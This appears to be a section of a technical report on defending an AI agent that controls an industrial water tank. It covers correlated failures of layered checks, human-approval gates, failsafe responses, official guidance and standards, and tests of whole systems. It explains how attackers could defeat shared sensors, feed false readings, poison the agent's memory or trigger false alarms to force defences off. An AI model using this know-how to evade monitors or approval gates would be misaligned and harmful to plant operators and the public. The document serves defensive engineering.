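If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and 1% of attacks succeed. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% succeed. When both checks use the same sensor, model or stolen credential, the second may miss everything the first missed, in which case 10% succeed, the same as with one check.

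Adding more checks does little to fix a shared weakness. Suppose the attacker controls the data server in 5% of attacks and both checks then fail, while in the other 95% they fail independently. The share of successful attacks is

5% + 95% × 1% ≈ 6%.

Adding a third check that reads the same server, and misses 10% of attacks when the server is intact, reduces the share of attacks that every check misses only to about 5.1%. If the third check has the same miss rate but uses the independent gauge, the share falls to about 0.6%.

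An attacker who knows the design will concentrate on the shared server, so the assumed 5% could become 100%. Engineers should therefore also count the separate defences an attacker has to defeat. To make the agent overflow the tank by giving it a false level, the attacker has to get that level past the host, falsify the gauge and disable the float switch. The first two steps are enough to empty the tank, because the float switch doesn't react to low water. An attacker with another route to the PLC can ignore the host and the gauge, so only the float switch can then prevent an overflow.

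A second check can still help when it shares a component with the first. In the fruit experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, having GPT-4o check its own plans cut the attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.1%, so roughly 15% of the attacks that got past the first call also got past the second. Measuring this for a whole system takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a tester needs about 300 attacks without a success.

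The order of the checks matters too. Hatami and colleagues discuss out-of-band confirmation, in which a person approves an action through a separate channel. In one passage, they recommend triggering it only when a detector raises an alarm. If the detector and the person each miss 10% of attacks, the person never sees the 10% that the detector missed, and wrongly approves 10% of the rest:

10% + 90% × 10% = 19%.

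If the person reviews every high-impact request and either check can block it, only 1% of attacks succeed, provided the two checks fail independently. The survey also lists confirming high-privilege commands as a use for this method, which is the safer arrangement as long as such commands are rare.

### When the response causes the harm

The response tier can damage a plant even when the alarm is correct. Hatami and colleagues say responses must not create unsafe physical states and recommend testing them in a digital twin before using them on working equipment.

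Suppose the water is at 4.0 m, demand is 40 litres a second and a false reading has just led the agent to set the inflow to 90. A detector raises the alarm.

| Response | Inflow afterwards | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the agent | 90 litres a second, because the PLC keeps the last setpoint | The water reaches the high limit after 500 seconds |
| Close the valve | None | The tank is empty after 83 minutes |
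| Restore the last confirmed inflow | 40 litres a second | The level stays steady until demand changes |
| Switch to a program that matches the measured outflow | The same as demand | The level stays steady if the flow meter is accurate |
| Switch off the PLC | Depends on what the valve does without a signal | Unknown until engineers check the valve |

Disconnecting the agent leaves the harmful setpoint in place and removes the one controller that might have corrected it. Restoring the last confirmed inflow is only a temporary fix, because if demand fell to 20 litres a second at night, the water would reach the high limit in about 21 minutes.

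CISA and its partners recommend a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, with the threshold for switching set in advance. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Manual control is therefore a safe fallback only if operators still practise it.

An attacker may also trigger a response deliberately. One response the survey lists is a failsafe that starts when sensors disagree by more than a set amount. An attacker who could tamper with one sensor could then interrupt the process at will. Revoking a stolen credential can have a similar effect if genuine sensors also use it, because the plant loses their readings too.

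SENTINEL's fifth phase sensibly includes a procedure for quickly switching off a security mechanism that disrupts operations. However, an attacker could cause false alarms until the operators used the procedure, so it should not disable the float switch or the inflow limits.

Some plants may let an AI agent carry out the security response itself. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, recommended human approval for high-impact actions by such agents. Disconnecting a controller during operation would count as high-impact. At the tank, the gate could restore the last confirmed inflow while a person decided.

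### Law, standards and advice

SENTINEL is a research proposal in a preprint, and no plant has to follow it. Engineers can also consult official advice and industrial standards, which differ in how binding they are.

| Source | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in OT guidance from CISA and partners, December 2025 | Voluntary advice | Whether to use AI, how to test it and how to fall back |
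| Guidance on AI agents from six agencies, May 2026 | Advice | Limited permissions, gradual deployment and human approval |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Standards, binding where a law, regulator or contract requires them | Separation of networks into zones |
| OWASP's agent threat model | Reference published by a security community | A list of threats to check |
| EU AI Act | Law | Legal duties for some AI systems |

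CISA and its partners advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their need without AI, a question SENTINEL mostly doesn't address. They also prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. An agent that only writes reports fits this advice, but the tank agent has to send commands back into the network to change the inflow. The agencies don't rule that out, but they recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved.

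Their advice on testing is similar to SENTINEL's fifth phase. Operators begin with simple tests on separate equipment, move to realistic systems with actual hardware, and only then try the AI in production.

The later guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers agents in general. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, it calls for human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as before a system reset. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises its approach as deploying agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. For the tank, this would mean starting with an agent that recommends an inflow to the operator and has no access to the PLC.

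Under the ISA/IEC 62443 series of standards for industrial control system security, engineers group equipment into zones and allow communication between zones only through defined connections, called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says plants that follow the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". He argues that a zone blocks an AI system from any outside connection the plant has not explicitly allowed.

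That protects the tank from an unknown server, but not from a false reading sent over a permitted connection. The data server has to communicate with the agent, and a conduit that allows a reading of 4.00 m will also allow one of 3.50 m. Zones are more useful for keeping defences independent. If the gauge and the data server are in separate zones, an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically gain access to the other. The series has several parts, each with its own editions, so a contract should name the part and edition it requires.

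OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, covers a narrower part of the problem. Hatami and colleagues report that its Agentic Security Initiative has produced a reference threat model that includes risks such as memory poisoning. At the tank, memory poisoning could be a false entry that stays in the agent's record and affects later decisions. The threat model helps in the second phase, but an engineer still needs to know the plant's timing and hazards to choose a defence.

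The survey classifies the EU AI Act as hard regulation, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO 42001 standard as soft law. Meeting an AI standard does not show that an industrial process is safe. CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. They add that regulations may require a full record of an AI system's decisions, which can be hard to produce.

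### Tests of complete systems

Hatami and colleagues describe their case study, ANCHOR-Grid, as end-to-end and grounded in a real smart grid deployment, but it involved a virtual grid and no language-model agent. They published ANCHOR-Grid before the survey, then used the survey to assign ANCHOR-Grid's features to SENTINEL's phases. The case study therefore shows that SENTINEL's terms can describe an existing design, but not that following SENTINEL's procedure leads to a better one.

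The phases also differ between the survey's procedure and its case study. In the procedure, engineers select defences in phase 3, design the layers in phase 4 and validate them in phase 5. In the case study, selection moves to phase 4 and the layered design to phase 5, while validation shares phase 6 with monitoring. Testing before deployment therefore no longer has its own phase, although it would provide the evidence that the layers work together. The procedure calls for tests of the whole system under normal load, under several simultaneous attacks and with reduced resources. The case study reports no such tests of an agent and its defences.

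Other researchers have tested parts of a complete system.

| Study | Agent | Attack | Defences | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR-Grid | None | Forged and replayed data | Signatures and mains frequency | Virtual grid |
| Xia | Three Claude models | False data from solar installations | Grid simulation and independent meters | Simulated grid |
| Chepuri and Srivastava | Claude and Qwen | Injected text | Authorisation and safety gates | None |
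| Joo and Kim | Language models | None | Limits on each command | Working air-handling plant |

The two studies that attacked an agent used no physical equipment, and the study that used a working plant didn't include an attack, so we can't simply multiply their results to estimate how a full set of defences would perform. Neither Xia nor Joo and Kim tested what happens when false readings reach both an agent and the filter that checks its commands.

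The agencies behind the May guidance call for evaluations designed specifically for agents, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Feng and colleagues want robot tests in which each action changes the next observation and an attack can spread between software and hardware. They suggest measuring how quickly a safety interlock responds, and how often and how fast a fallback takes over after testers introduce a fault. In the tank example, the fallback would pass if it took over before the water reached 4.44 m.
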